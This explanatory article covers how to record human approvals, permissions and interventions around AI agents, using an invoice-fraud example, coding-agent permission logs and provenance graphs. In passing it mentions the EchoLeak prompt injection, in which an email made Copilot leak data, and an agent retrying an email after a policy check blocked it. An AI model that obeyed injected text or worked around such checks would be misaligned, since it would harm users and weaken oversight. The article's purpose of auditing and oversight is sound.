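# Decision timelines for AI agents: recording human input and assigning responsibility

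## What a decision timeline records

A decision timeline is a dated sequence of the steps an AI agent took and every human input that shaped those steps or could have stopped them. Writers on the subject also call it a decision trail or decision journal. Firms, auditors and courts can use one when somebody disputes an agent's action, such as paying the wrong account or emailing a confidential file. The agent's steps are comparatively easy to record because its software can log them as it runs. Records of the human input, including who set the limits, who clicked "approve" and who saw a warning and let it pass, are often in other systems, and sometimes nobody kept them. A timeline can explain how an outcome came about and help settle who answers for it, though it may do one without the other.

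### The agent's loop and its trace

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting in the world over many steps with little human direction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, with image classifiers low on the scale and a system that could plan and book a holiday much higher. The paper defines the user as the person or group that gives the agent instructions, and the deployer as the entity that runs the system and serves it to users. The operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its settings, may be either the user or the deployer.

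Most agents today consist of a language model surrounded by ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, some general instructions and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and the values to use with it, for instance "look up supplier 4471 in the register". The scaffolding runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then names the next call. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, the run hits a limit or a person stops it. Saving each turn of the loop produces a trace, which is the machine-made record of one run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results.

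A good trace establishes the order of the agent's steps but is a much weaker record of what people contributed. A typed instruction appears as a prompt, but a spending limit that a manager set in January may leave no mark on the trace of an April run, except that the agent does not stop to ask. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) finds that current traces rarely mark approvals, retries and handoffs as separate phases. In its example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log contains both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two actions cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around a rule.

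Public documents on agent systems also show monitoring more often than they show where an agent can be stopped. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 of these documents, 46 of them research papers, and coded which controls a reader could identify. Traces or monitoring were clear in 37 documents, while the point at which someone or something could halt the agent before a consequential step was clear in 6. The study had one primary coder and a hand-picked sample, so the counts describe what these documents show, not how often companies use these controls.

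In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent and are held by deployers and by the providers of the tools it calls. One purpose was to let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to "specific user choices". They left the level of detail open, partly because a detailed log of what an agent does for someone also records much about that person.

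*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (training data, the system prompt, the scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors, which are observable flaws in how the agent took in its inputs, interpreted them, chose an action or carried it out. To test which of these applied, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. The paper divides these into eighteen kinds of information, which include user prompts, reasoning traces and timestamps but not a person's approval, rejection or interruption.

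That scheme covers human choices only marginally. Under it, developers should record how the agent got access to a tool, for example through the user's credentials, and they could ask users to volunteer the permissions they had granted, since users may be the only ones who have that information. This is a little odd, because the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has a whole level for unsafe supervision, and their own three groups have no counterpart to it. The omission matters little in their worked case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. An investigator there would mainly want the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces. The omission matters more when a person handled the agent's erroneous output before it took effect.

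Retention periods also limit what a timeline can include. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they store nothing unless the law requires it. If a customer complains after two months, the provider may have no copy of the trace.

### Human input before, during and after a run

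Human input covers any instruction, setting, permission, approval, rejection, edit, interruption or takeover by a person. Before a run, somebody states the goal, chooses the settings and may grant a standing permission, which is a rule that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking each time. A standing permission can be the most important human decision in the timeline, but it is easy to overlook because it may have been granted months before the run. Recording the date of the grant is not enough to show that the permission was valid when the agent used it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) points out that a bare log of the use cannot show this either. Validity depends on whether someone had granted the permission, whether it covered the action and whether anyone had since revoked it. Shi and DiFranzo use the term "autonomy creep" for the way defaults,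 remembered permissions and fewer prompts widen an agent's scope. When this happens, there may be no single moment at which anyone decided to widen it.

During the run, a person can approve one specific proposed action before the agent takes it. They can also reject a proposed action, which matters later if the agent proposes an altered version, as in the email example. An edit makes the person part author of whatever follows. An interruption halts the run. In a takeover, the person does the task directly, and if the person and agent share an account, it may be hard to tell afterwards who took which step. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, the agent's log has three, and nobody can establish whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

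The number of approvals is a poor measure of how closely someone watched a run. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models and its coding agent. Experienced users shifted towards automatic approval but also interrupted more often. Someone may therefore have watched a run closely while approving few actions, or approved forty without paying attention.

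Review and correction come after the run. Neither can have caused the original outcome, but both help show when somebody knew of the mistake, which matters if the agent later repeated it. A check placed after the action it was meant to control becomes a review. Shi and DiFranzo remark that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes decision journals that hold approvals, overrides and corrective interventions alongside the agent's own steps.

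A missed intervention is harder to record than any of these. A person had the information and the power to stop the agent but did not, and by default the log has no entry for something that did not happen. To reconstruct a missed intervention, an investigator needs to know what the alert said, who received it, when it arrived and when the recipient opened it, as well as what that person was allowed to do and how long stopping was still possible. Janssen points out more generally that an execution log does not show whether a human had authority and a usable window at the moment of decision. He claims only that this information is necessary. A record that includes it may still be incomplete or false, and there are no results yet from his planned experiment, in which expert panels would try to answer such questions from thinner and richer records. A timeline can also make the recipient look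 more careless than he was if it shows the one alert that turned out to matter and leaves out the two hundred others from the same morning.

### The fields of a human entry

An entry for a human input needs to record who acted, in what role, when, what the screen showed, what options the person had, how long they took, what they decided and which agent action the decision applied to. Published lists cover most of this. *ANASSA* (2026), which describes an architecture for spatial AI agents, lists the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the version of the plan that the person authorised. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that a user approved something, from a decision trail, which also shows what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, rejected, edited or escalated. Neither list includes the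 time taken or the options available, although both help show whether the person really checked the action.

It is easy to record incorrectly what the screen showed, because software holds far more data than it displays. A log can correctly list an invoice as available when the reviewer saw only a three-line digest of it. In TechTarget's hiring example, a recruiter may work from a software summary of an interview, and the employer later has to find out what the summary left out. Shi and DiFranzo raise the same concern about agents whose users approve a summary that omits the affected accounts. The safest practice is to store the text that was displayed.

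Linking the decision to an action is also harder than it sounds, because agents often record their own approvals. In the main version of Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm states that a person approves every external email. On 6 March its agent sends an attachment to a press address, and the agent's log has a confirmation under an employee's account. The firm issues permissions through a separate server, which has no grant for that recipient and file. In Zhao's reading, the log shows only that the chat interface registered a confirmation under that account. A grant for the exact recipient and attachment, in a log that the agent does not write, would be far better evidence of approval, though it still would not show what the approver understood.

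How much of this a firm should keep depends on the stakes. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a control for financial firms from the open-source foundation FINOS, tells them to document when and how human input or approval affected an agent's decisions. It sets out four tiers of logging. The lowest is for low-stakes work under human oversight, and it replaces the detailed audit trail with the human check because, in some settings, a leak of the logs would do more harm than not having them. A firm on this tier therefore relies on a person's attention and keeps very little evidence of it.

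### An invoice paid to the wrong account

To illustrate the fields, suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An accounts clerk receives a summary of the payments and has until noon to put any of them on hold. The agent then makes the rest.

| Time | Who or what acted | What happened | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Jan, 10:00 | Finance director | Sets a standing permission: the agent may pay invoices below €25,000 from registered suppliers without asking | Settings log |
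| 2 Mar, 15:20 | Systems administrator | Shortens the payment summary to supplier, amount and due date | Settings log |
| 14 Apr, 08:52 | Fraudster in a supplier's mailbox | Sends the supplier's real invoice for €24,000 with a different bank account | Mail server |
| 14 Apr, 08:53 | Agent | Reads the invoice and changes the account in the supplier register | Trace |
| 14 Apr, 08:53 | Accounting system | Sends a "bank details changed" alert to the purchasing officer | Alert log |
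| 14 Apr, 09:10 | Purchasing officer | Opens the alert, has the power to freeze the supplier, does nothing | Alert log, access rights |
| 14 Apr, 09:40 | Agent | Finds the sum below the limit, schedules the payment and posts the summary | Trace |
| 14 Apr, 09:41:06 | Accounts clerk | Opens the summary, can hold the payment or open the invoice, presses "no objection" after 14 seconds | Review log |
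| 14 Apr, 12:00 | Agent | Pays €24,000 into the new account | Trace, bank statement |
| 28 Apr, 11:15 | Finance director | Hears from the real supplier that no money has come and blocks the account | Case file |

Judging from the trace alone, the agent seems to be at fault, because it took a new account number from an email and paid into it. If the record adds only that a clerk approved the payment, the fault seems to be the clerk's for checking it and letting it through.

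The standing permission makes the clerk look less at fault. In January, the finance director had decided that payments of this size could go out without approval, with no exception for suppliers whose bank details had just changed, so the clerk's check wasn't required. The text of the summary makes the clerk look even less at fault. It showed a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and a due date, but no account number, because the administrator had removed it six weeks earlier. The administrator and whoever asked for shorter summaries now need a closer look.

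The duration shifts some of the responsibility back to the clerk. Fourteen seconds is enough time to read three items, but probably not enough to open the invoice and compare the account with an earlier one, which the clerk could have done. If the clerk had ninety summaries to get through before noon, though, the short duration reflects the workload more than the clerk. The length of the queue would help distinguish these cases, but few people would think to log it.

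Only the alert log shows that the purchasing officer was involved. Her missed intervention is the clearest in the table because she had both the warning and the power to act on it. The clerk also had the power to act and could have seen the information with one click. Whether the clerk counts as having had the information depends on what the job required, which the firm's procedures, and perhaps a court, would determine.

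### Cause, accountability and liability

"Who was responsible?" can mean three things here. Causal contribution is the difference a step made to the outcome, whether or not anyone was at fault. Accountability is the duty to explain one's part to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

To assess causal contribution, lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a step contributed to the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is easy to apply to some rows of the table. If the agent had not changed the register, the money would have gone to the old account. The clerk's click is harder to assess. Without the click, the agent would still have paid at noon, but if the clerk had placed a hold instead, the money would have stayed where it was. The answer depends on which alternative is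 compared with the click, and choosing a hold already assumes something about what the clerk ought to have done.

The shortened summary contributed to the payment only if the clerk would have noticed the changed account number had it been on the screen. No log of this run can show that, but a firm could give the fuller summary to other clerks and count how many stop the payment. The standing permission raises a similar problem. Without it, the director would have had to approve the invoice personally, but perhaps from the same three-line summary.

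Several steps, including the fraudster's email, pass the but-for test, and the test does not rank them. It can also miss a contribution. Suppose the firm had required only one of two managers to sign, and both had signed. If either manager had not signed, the payment would still have gone out, so by the but-for test neither made a difference. Researchers have built formal methods based on the same kind of question, which look for the step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed.

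Shi and DiFranzo, following Mark Bovens, describe accountability as answering to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log can serve as evidence in that procedure. Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. On their account, no agent system can be accountable unless its records make an audit possible. The wider definition fits the invoice case better because the finance director owes an explanation for a limit without exceptions, although he took no action on the morning of the payment. The supplier also has a fair claim to an explanation but cannot see any of the logs.

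Liability depends on contracts, statutes and standards of care that are not in the timeline. The company will probably still owe the supplier €24,000, even if everyone acted reasonably, because the supplier has not been paid. The clerk, whose hold would have prevented the loss, may only have to give a manager an explanation. As Zhao notes, a finding that an agent broke or followed a stated policy does not by itself decide liability. The timeline still limits what a court can find. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that traces cannot support a liability assessment unless they show who controlled a given part of the workflow, what evidence was available and when intervention was possible. For the clerk, the timeline would need to show the three-line summary, the hold button and the noon deadline.

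## Permission logs and code review in coding agents

Coding agents show how a product in everyday use records human input. Their makers publish the event formats, and the work usually ends up in a shared repository that keeps its own history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission first, except for actions it treats as safe. A firm can export a log of each session to its own log store through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, this export is off by default. A firm that never turned it on may have only the session transcripts on the developer's machine, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days unless configured otherwise.

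### The permission event

Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event each time it settles whether a tool call may go ahead. The event contains the tool's name, an identifier for that call, a decision (`accept` or `reject`) and the source of the decision. The source is the field that helps tell an approval from a standing permission. It has six possible values, which have these meanings in an ordinary terminal session:

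| Source | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Accept or reject | Claude Code applied a setting, rule, permission mode or earlier grant without asking anyone, or its permission prompt failed |
| `hook` | Accept or reject | A check that someone had attached to Claude Code returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | Accept | A person chose "yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for later calls |
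| `user_temporary` | Accept | A person allowed this one call, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | Reject | A person closed the prompt without answering |
| `user_reject` | Reject | A person chose "no" |

The `config` value covers the most sources. The decision may come from the developer's own rules, the project's settings, company policy, an option typed when starting the program, or a permission granted earlier in the session, and the event does not show which. The value shows that nobody approved the call at that moment, but not who had given standing permission for it. That may have been the developer, a colleague who added a rule to the project's settings, or an administrator who imposed one on the whole firm.

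A person may also have made a decision that is logged with `hook` as its source. Hooks can be shell commands, web requests or other agents. If a hook forwards the question to a manager on another system and she clicks "yes", the event will still have `hook` as its source, and only the other system's log can show that she was involved.

Every event has a `session.id`, and events that follow from one instruction share a `prompt.id`. Events also have an `event.sequence` number, from a counter that starts at 0 when the program starts and goes up with each event. If the developer closes the program and resumes the session later, the counter restarts but the `session.id` stays the same, so later events in a session can have lower numbers than earlier ones. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to order events with the same timestamp.

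### A sample session

In this invented example, a developer works in a terminal with manual approval on and asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. In March she saved a rule that lets it run the project's tests without asking. Her firm exports the log but has not turned on recording of prompt text or tool details. The table omits model requests and tool results, so its sequence numbers have gaps. The Bash tool runs shell commands, and a push uploads changes to the shared repository.

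| Time | Sequence | Event in the log | What happened (not in the log) | Did a person approve it then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | 9 | `user_prompt`, 58 characters | The developer asks for a repair | She gave an instruction |
| 14:02:11 | 12 | `tool_decision`: Read, accept, `config` | The agent opens the test file | No, the tool counts as safe |
| 14:02:40 | 16 | `tool_decision`: Edit, accept, `user_temporary` | She allows edits for the whole session | Yes |
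| 14:02:58 | 20 | `tool_decision`: Edit, accept, `config` | The agent changes a second file | No, it ran on the 14:02:40 grant |
| 14:03:09 | 24 | `tool_decision`: Bash, accept, `config` | The agent runs the tests | No, it ran on the March rule |
| 14:04:15 | 28 | `tool_decision`: Bash, reject, `user_reject` | She refuses a push that would overwrite a colleague's work | She rejected it |
| 14:04:50 | 30 | `user_prompt`, 43 characters | She asks for a push to a new branch | She gave an instruction |
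| 14:05:06 | 33 | `tool_decision`: Bash, accept, `user_temporary` | She allows the new push | Yes |

An investigator with only the log would learn that a person approved two calls and rejected one, and that three calls ran without a prompt. That is better than the traces that Nian and colleagues criticised, which omitted the blocked first attempt. But the three `config` entries look the same, although one call ran because Anthropic considers the tool safe, another because of a click eighteen seconds earlier, and the third because of a rule from March. The `user_permanent` event that created the March rule is in another session's log, which the firm may no longer have.

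The click at 14:02:40 is also ambiguous, because it would have produced the same event if the developer had allowed only that one edit. To find out whether she had authorised the second edit, an investigator would have to rule out every other setting that could have let it through.

A colleague would most likely ask about the two push attempts, but the log has the least detail on this part of the session. It shows only a rejected Bash call and an accepted Bash call, and it would look the same if the accepted push had been the one that overwrote the colleague's work. With tool details switched on, the log would include both commands in full.

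### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Developers can also start Claude Code from a script, or build their own agents on it with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit. According to Anthropic's guide, the kit emits the same data because it runs the same program. But the source values have a different meaning in these runs. When a call matches a saved rule, the event's source is `user_permanent`, whereas in a terminal session it would be `config`. A script that runs tests every night could therefore produce hundreds of `user_permanent` events with nobody present. Anyone counting approvals needs to know which kind of run produced the log.

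Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged `user_reject` when the permission prompt itself failed, for example because the connection closed while a request was waiting. Logs from those earlier versions can therefore show a refusal by a person who never saw the prompt. The events include the version number, so an investigator can at least tell which logs have this problem.

Issue 26059 in the program's public repository describes a larger gap, in which unattended runs of version 2.1.42 sent events for tool results but no `tool_decision` events. Anthropic's reference now defines `tool_decision` values for such runs, which suggests that they do emit the event. claudekit, an unofficial summary of Claude Code releases, also lists a fix in version 2.1.161 for events that the program dropped when they occurred before telemetry had finished starting. That could be a different fault, and it is unconfirmed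 whether Anthropic fixed the one in issue 26059.

An operator can test for the gap by matching call identifiers between `tool_decision` and `tool_result` events. In the current format, the gap would mostly affect records of rejected calls. An accepted call would still have its permission source recorded in the `tool_result` event. A rejected call never runs, so it produces no result, and without a `tool_decision` event the event log would contain no record of the permission decision.

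### The approval policy in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an event with almost the same name, `codex.tool_decision`. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), places it between the model's request for a tool and the tool's execution. A `conversation.id` links the events of one session, as `session.id` does in Claude Code, and another field identifies the OpenAI account. The shared fields Vaughan lists do not include a sequence counter.

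A more useful difference is in how Codex records standing permissions. In *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry*, Vaughan (2026) describes an event, emitted once at the start of each session, that records the approval policy and the sandbox mode. The approval policy governs when Codex must ask for approval, and the sandbox mode limits what its commands can reach. The same log therefore contains the general permission and the actions that relied on it, so an investigator who later finds an unapproved command can check whether the policy required approval.

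Claude Code spreads this information over several events. One records each change of permission mode, such as a switch from manual approval to a mode that bypasses permission checks. Since version 2.1.274, another can record the settings that administrators imposed on the session, but it redacts most of their content. For example, it records a rule against reading a particular folder as a rule about reading and omits the folder. Neither product's events provide a dated history of who chose a setting and why. A firm would have to keep earlier versions of the settings files to have that history.

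### What the events leave out

By default, Claude Code logs the length of a prompt but not its text, and it omits the arguments of tool calls and the text of the model's answers. This is reasonable because commands and prompts can contain passwords or customer data, but a firm that keeps the defaults will have a log showing that someone made a request and approved an action, without showing what the request or action was. Even the fullest setting, which exports the raw traffic with the model, omits the model's extended reasoning because Claude Code always removes it.

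Turning on all logging would show the command, but not what the developer saw on the screen or understood. A trace feature, which Anthropic still labels as beta and which is off by default, partly captures how long she took by recording how long each call waited for a permission decision.

Some human input has no event of its own. Anthropic's list of events includes none for a developer interrupting the agent mid-turn, so the best sign of an interruption may be the new prompt that follows it. Claude Code also logs a `user_prompt` event on turns it starts by itself, so the event doesn't prove that someone typed a prompt.

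Claude Code logs an `api_refusal` event when the model declines a request with the formal status "refusal", even though no tool call took place. If the model declines in ordinary prose without that status, the log contains only an answer whose text is hidden by default. An investigator who looked only at `tool_decision` events would miss both kinds of refusal and might conclude that the agent had never objected to its instructions.

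The name attached to an event also needs checking. In a normal session, it is the developer's account, even for actions that the agent took without asking. If the firm connects through a plain API key, the log doesn't record an account, only identifiers for the session and usually the installation. In the channel sessions of Claude Tag, a service that lets colleagues call on Claude by tagging it, the agent works under an identity shared by the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields there to find out who made the request. Relying on any of these records also assumes that nobody has since altered the log, which cannot be checked from the fields alone.

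### How people use automatic approval

How much can be inferred from an approval or its absence depends partly on how people normally use these prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind the Digital Watch summary, used interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from beginning to end, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build their own agents. Anthropic could see the API calls only one at a time. A privacy-preserving tool analysed the material, using Claude to classify it, so the researchers could not read the underlying sessions to check the classifications.

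Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirecting.

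The figures fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. Someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, so a switch to automatic approval could raise the interruption rate without anyone paying more attention. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In a single timeline, an interruption is decent evidence that someone was watching at that moment, but a long run without one could mean either that the developer was satisfied or that she was away.

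The API data are harder to use for this purpose. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Anthropic could not see any review that customers did in their own systems, so some agents that looked unsupervised may have been supervised.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence on whether an approval shows that the user reviewed the command. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection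 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The other 910 testers approved a command that they should have stopped, and in a permission log each of those clicks would look like any other approval. The result has limits, since Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual approval. The testers also used a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Even so, the decline over a session gives investigators a reason to count the prompts that a person had already answered that day, and to give the fortieth approval in an hour less weight than the first.

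Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a plan leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command. Still, approval of a plan may be better evidence than approval of a command that someone considered what the agent was going to do.

Standing permissions are often very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and most of these rules covered an entire interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically the same as allowing any command, because a Python script can do almost anything. A `config` entry may therefore record an action allowed by a rule that a developer wrote to save clicks, without that action in mind.

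Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier model judges each proposed action and makes most of the approval decisions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Many users now go without individual approvals because of Anthropic's default rather than anything they did. The permission log lists `config` as the source of the classifier's decisions, as it does for a developer's own rules. Anthropic's monitoring page for Cowork, its desktop agent, describes a newer field, `classifier_verdict`, which identifies the calls that the classifier allowed or blocked. If a log lacks that field, an investigator may be unable to tell the classifier's decision from a developer's old rule.

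### Review in the shared repository

A session log covers one developer and one agent. On a shared project, their work normally goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the common code. Colleagues can read, comment on and approve it. The repository platform, often GitHub, records this additional series of human inputs.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined what published documents show about that record. They posted the preprint in August 2026 and revised it substantially in September. They collected 121 items, 107 of them distinct, including documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub's pull request controls, as well as eighteen policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task through review, approval and merging to deployment.

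For each event, they asked about five dimensions. Authority is who may cause the event, and execution is who carried it out and under which recorded identity. Verification is who has to check the work and whether the software holds it back until they do. Consequence is who is responsible for the output under the provider's terms. Record is the evidence that the event took place and how long that evidence lasts.

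The terms often require the user to check the agent's output, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show the user had done so. For a review of Copilot's work, the record they list is a comment, "if submitted". By that account, a colleague who spends an hour reading a pull request and finds nothing wrong leaves no record unless they comment, and a comment of "looks good" doesn't show that they read it. An approval does create an event, but GitHub's audit log, as documented, records only that someone submitted a review, not whether it was favourable.

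Compulsory checks have a similar weakness. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button to approve them. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the software can only require the click. A stronger control is that the developer who asked Copilot for a pull request cannot approve it, so a project that requires approvals needs a second person to take part. The record then shows that two people were involved, but not that either of them read the changes.

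Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use, but Cursor also offers a product that assesses pull requests and approves those below a risk level the user has set. Farrag and Saber accept that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, the user remains responsible even after delegating the evaluation, so the terms and the product do not strictly contradict each other. The difficulty is in proving who made the judgement, because an approval has the same form whether it came from a person or Cursor's software. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent. However, Cursor's automations can run under the account of the user who configured them or under a shared team account, and none of the collected pages states that GitHub would mark the shared account as an agent.

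In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and a person can then retry the action with a manual approval. Outside auto mode, the documentation only advises people to review changes before merging. Farrag and Saber also mention the documentation's warning that compaction, which condenses earlier conversation to save space, can remove limits that a user typed into the conversation. A timeline could then show a clear instruction not to merge, followed by a merge, even though the instruction was no longer in the text that the model received. Claude Code logs compaction events, so an investigator could check whether one occurred between the instruction and the merge.

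The study examines documents and states that it cannot show what developers do. A second coder independently classified part of the material on verification and mostly agreed with the first (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 on whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 on who performs it). Claims that something is missing were much less reliable. When eight such claims were tested, later readers refuted five by finding a relevant passage. The claim that there is no record of a completed check could in principle be refuted too, since a page outside the collection might describe one.

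Farrag and Saber cite older research on three open-source projects, where components had more defects after release if their changes had received little review, including approval without any discussion. This is a correlation across many changes and proves nothing about a particular reviewer. But a timeline that keeps review comments as well as approvals will give investigators a better idea of how seriously people checked the code.

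### Naming the agent in a commit

The most lasting record is usually the commit, a saved set of changes with an author and a message. Git, the software that stores commits, lets developers name a co-author in a line at the end of the message. Products use these fields differently. Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code lists the agent as co-author, though users can turn this off. Devin commits under the name of its own bot, and Cursor signs its commits and marks them with a badge.

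A search for commits whose author is an agent would therefore find Copilot's and miss many of Claude Code's. A missing co-author line doesn't show that a person wrote the code unaided, because someone may have disabled the line. The line can appear whether the agent made a small correction or wrote a thousand lines of code that nobody read, so it doesn't show how the work was divided. Claude Code also replies to reviewers under the developer's own GitHub account, and only a label in the text shows that the agent wrote the reply.

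When reconstructing an error, a link from the commit to the agent's session is more useful than the author's name. Copilot's commit messages include a link to the session logs. In Claude Code, if the firm has switched on tool details, the result event for a successful commit contains the commit's identifier. An investigator can trace a faulty line to the commit that introduced it, and then to the session, its instructions and its permission decisions. This link is missing if the developer makes the commit by hand in another window, or if tool details were off when the session began.

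## Provenance graphs, hash chains and signed payment mandates

An investigator tracing a faulty line of code to the person who allowed it has to match identifiers across a commit, a session log and perhaps an old settings file, and trust that nobody has edited them. Other designs do part of this work in advance. A provenance graph stores the links between an outcome and the people, software and data behind it. A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A signed mandate lets an outsider, such as a shop, check what a buyer authorised before it completes the sale.

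### Entities, activities and agents

Provenance is a record of which inputs, activities and actors produced a result. The most widely used vocabulary for it is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out the data model, which has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a prompt or an approval. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, as the metadata organisation Dublin Core summarises it, "bears responsibility for an activity or the existence of an entity". This meaning is broader than the usual one in AI, since a clerk, a company and an AI system can all be PROV agents.

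Tracing an outcome to a person relies mainly on four relations. An activity `used` an entity, an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity, an activity `wasAssociatedWith` an agent, and one agent `actedOnBehalfOf` another. The last relation makes the first agent a subordinate and the second responsible for what the subordinate did in that activity.

Suppose the company in the invoice example had required a manager to approve each payment. A small graph of one payment would have five nodes: the payment and the manager's review (both activities), the approval (an entity), and the manager and the AI agent (both PROV agents). These links connect them:

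| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | `used` | Approval |
| Approval | `wasGeneratedBy` | Review |
| Review | `wasAssociatedWith` | Manager |
| Payment | `wasAssociatedWith` | AI agent |
| AI agent | `actedOnBehalfOf` | Manager |

Two routes lead from the payment to the manager. The one through the approval shows that she consented to this payment, while the one through the AI agent shows only that it was working for her. If the agent had paid without asking, the approval and the review would be missing, but the graph would still lead to her through the agent. A standing permission would be another entity that the payment used, generated by the finance director's action in January. That action would be two links from the payment in the graph, but three months and thousands of rows away in a plain timeline.

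The links are still only claims by whoever set up the recording. `actedOnBehalfOf` needs the most care because it assigns responsibility, and the company could as easily have named the finance director as the manager. `used` means that the payment software took the approval as an input. It doesn't show that the manager read the invoice, or that the payment would have failed without her, which is a question for causal attribution methods.

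### How PROV-AGENT records a model's decision

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents built on language models. It makes the AI agent a subclass of the PROV agent and represents each tool use as an activity associated with the AI agent. Workflow tasks that involve no AI are also activities, but they are not associated with the AI agent. When a tool calls a language model, that call is a separate activity that uses a prompt and a description of the model and generates a response. The resulting decision is an entity attributed to the AI agent, and later activities can use it like any other data.

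Developers record all this with Flowcept, an open-source program. They add a one-line marker to each function that serves as a tool, and Flowcept saves the function's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The demonstration concerned metal printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the planned workflow, sensors measure each layer of a part as the printer builds it. A physics model on a supercomputer simulates possible settings for the next layers, an analysis program scores them, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each choice is an input to the next, so a bad one can affect every later layer. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a distributed workflow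 that imitated the planned one.

They gave five example queries:

- What was the full ancestry of a decision, back to the first sensor data?
- Which scores did the agent have for layer 2, what did it choose, and why?
- Which prompt and response led to a surprising decision?
- Which later decisions did this one influence?
- Where did faulty data come from, and what did it affect?

The "why" in these answers is the model's response, and any reasons the model wrote there may not describe how it arrived at the choice. The evaluation shows that the graph can be used to answer such questions, but Souza and colleagues did not test whether it helps people find the cause of a fault faster, or more often, than ordinary logs do.

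PROV-AGENT can represent some human input. It can associate a person or organisation with a campaign, which is a group of related workflows. It represents the scientist's experiment setup as an entity, and the agent's context can include user guidance. But the model has no class for an approval, a rejection or a takeover, so anyone building the invoice graph would have to define the review and the approval themselves. An earlier extension, PROV-DfA (Souza and Mattoso, 2018), records human actions in workflows that people steer. Souza and colleagues describe it as complementary to PROV-AGENT. A company could in principle combine the two, since both extend the same standard, although the 2025 demonstration did not.

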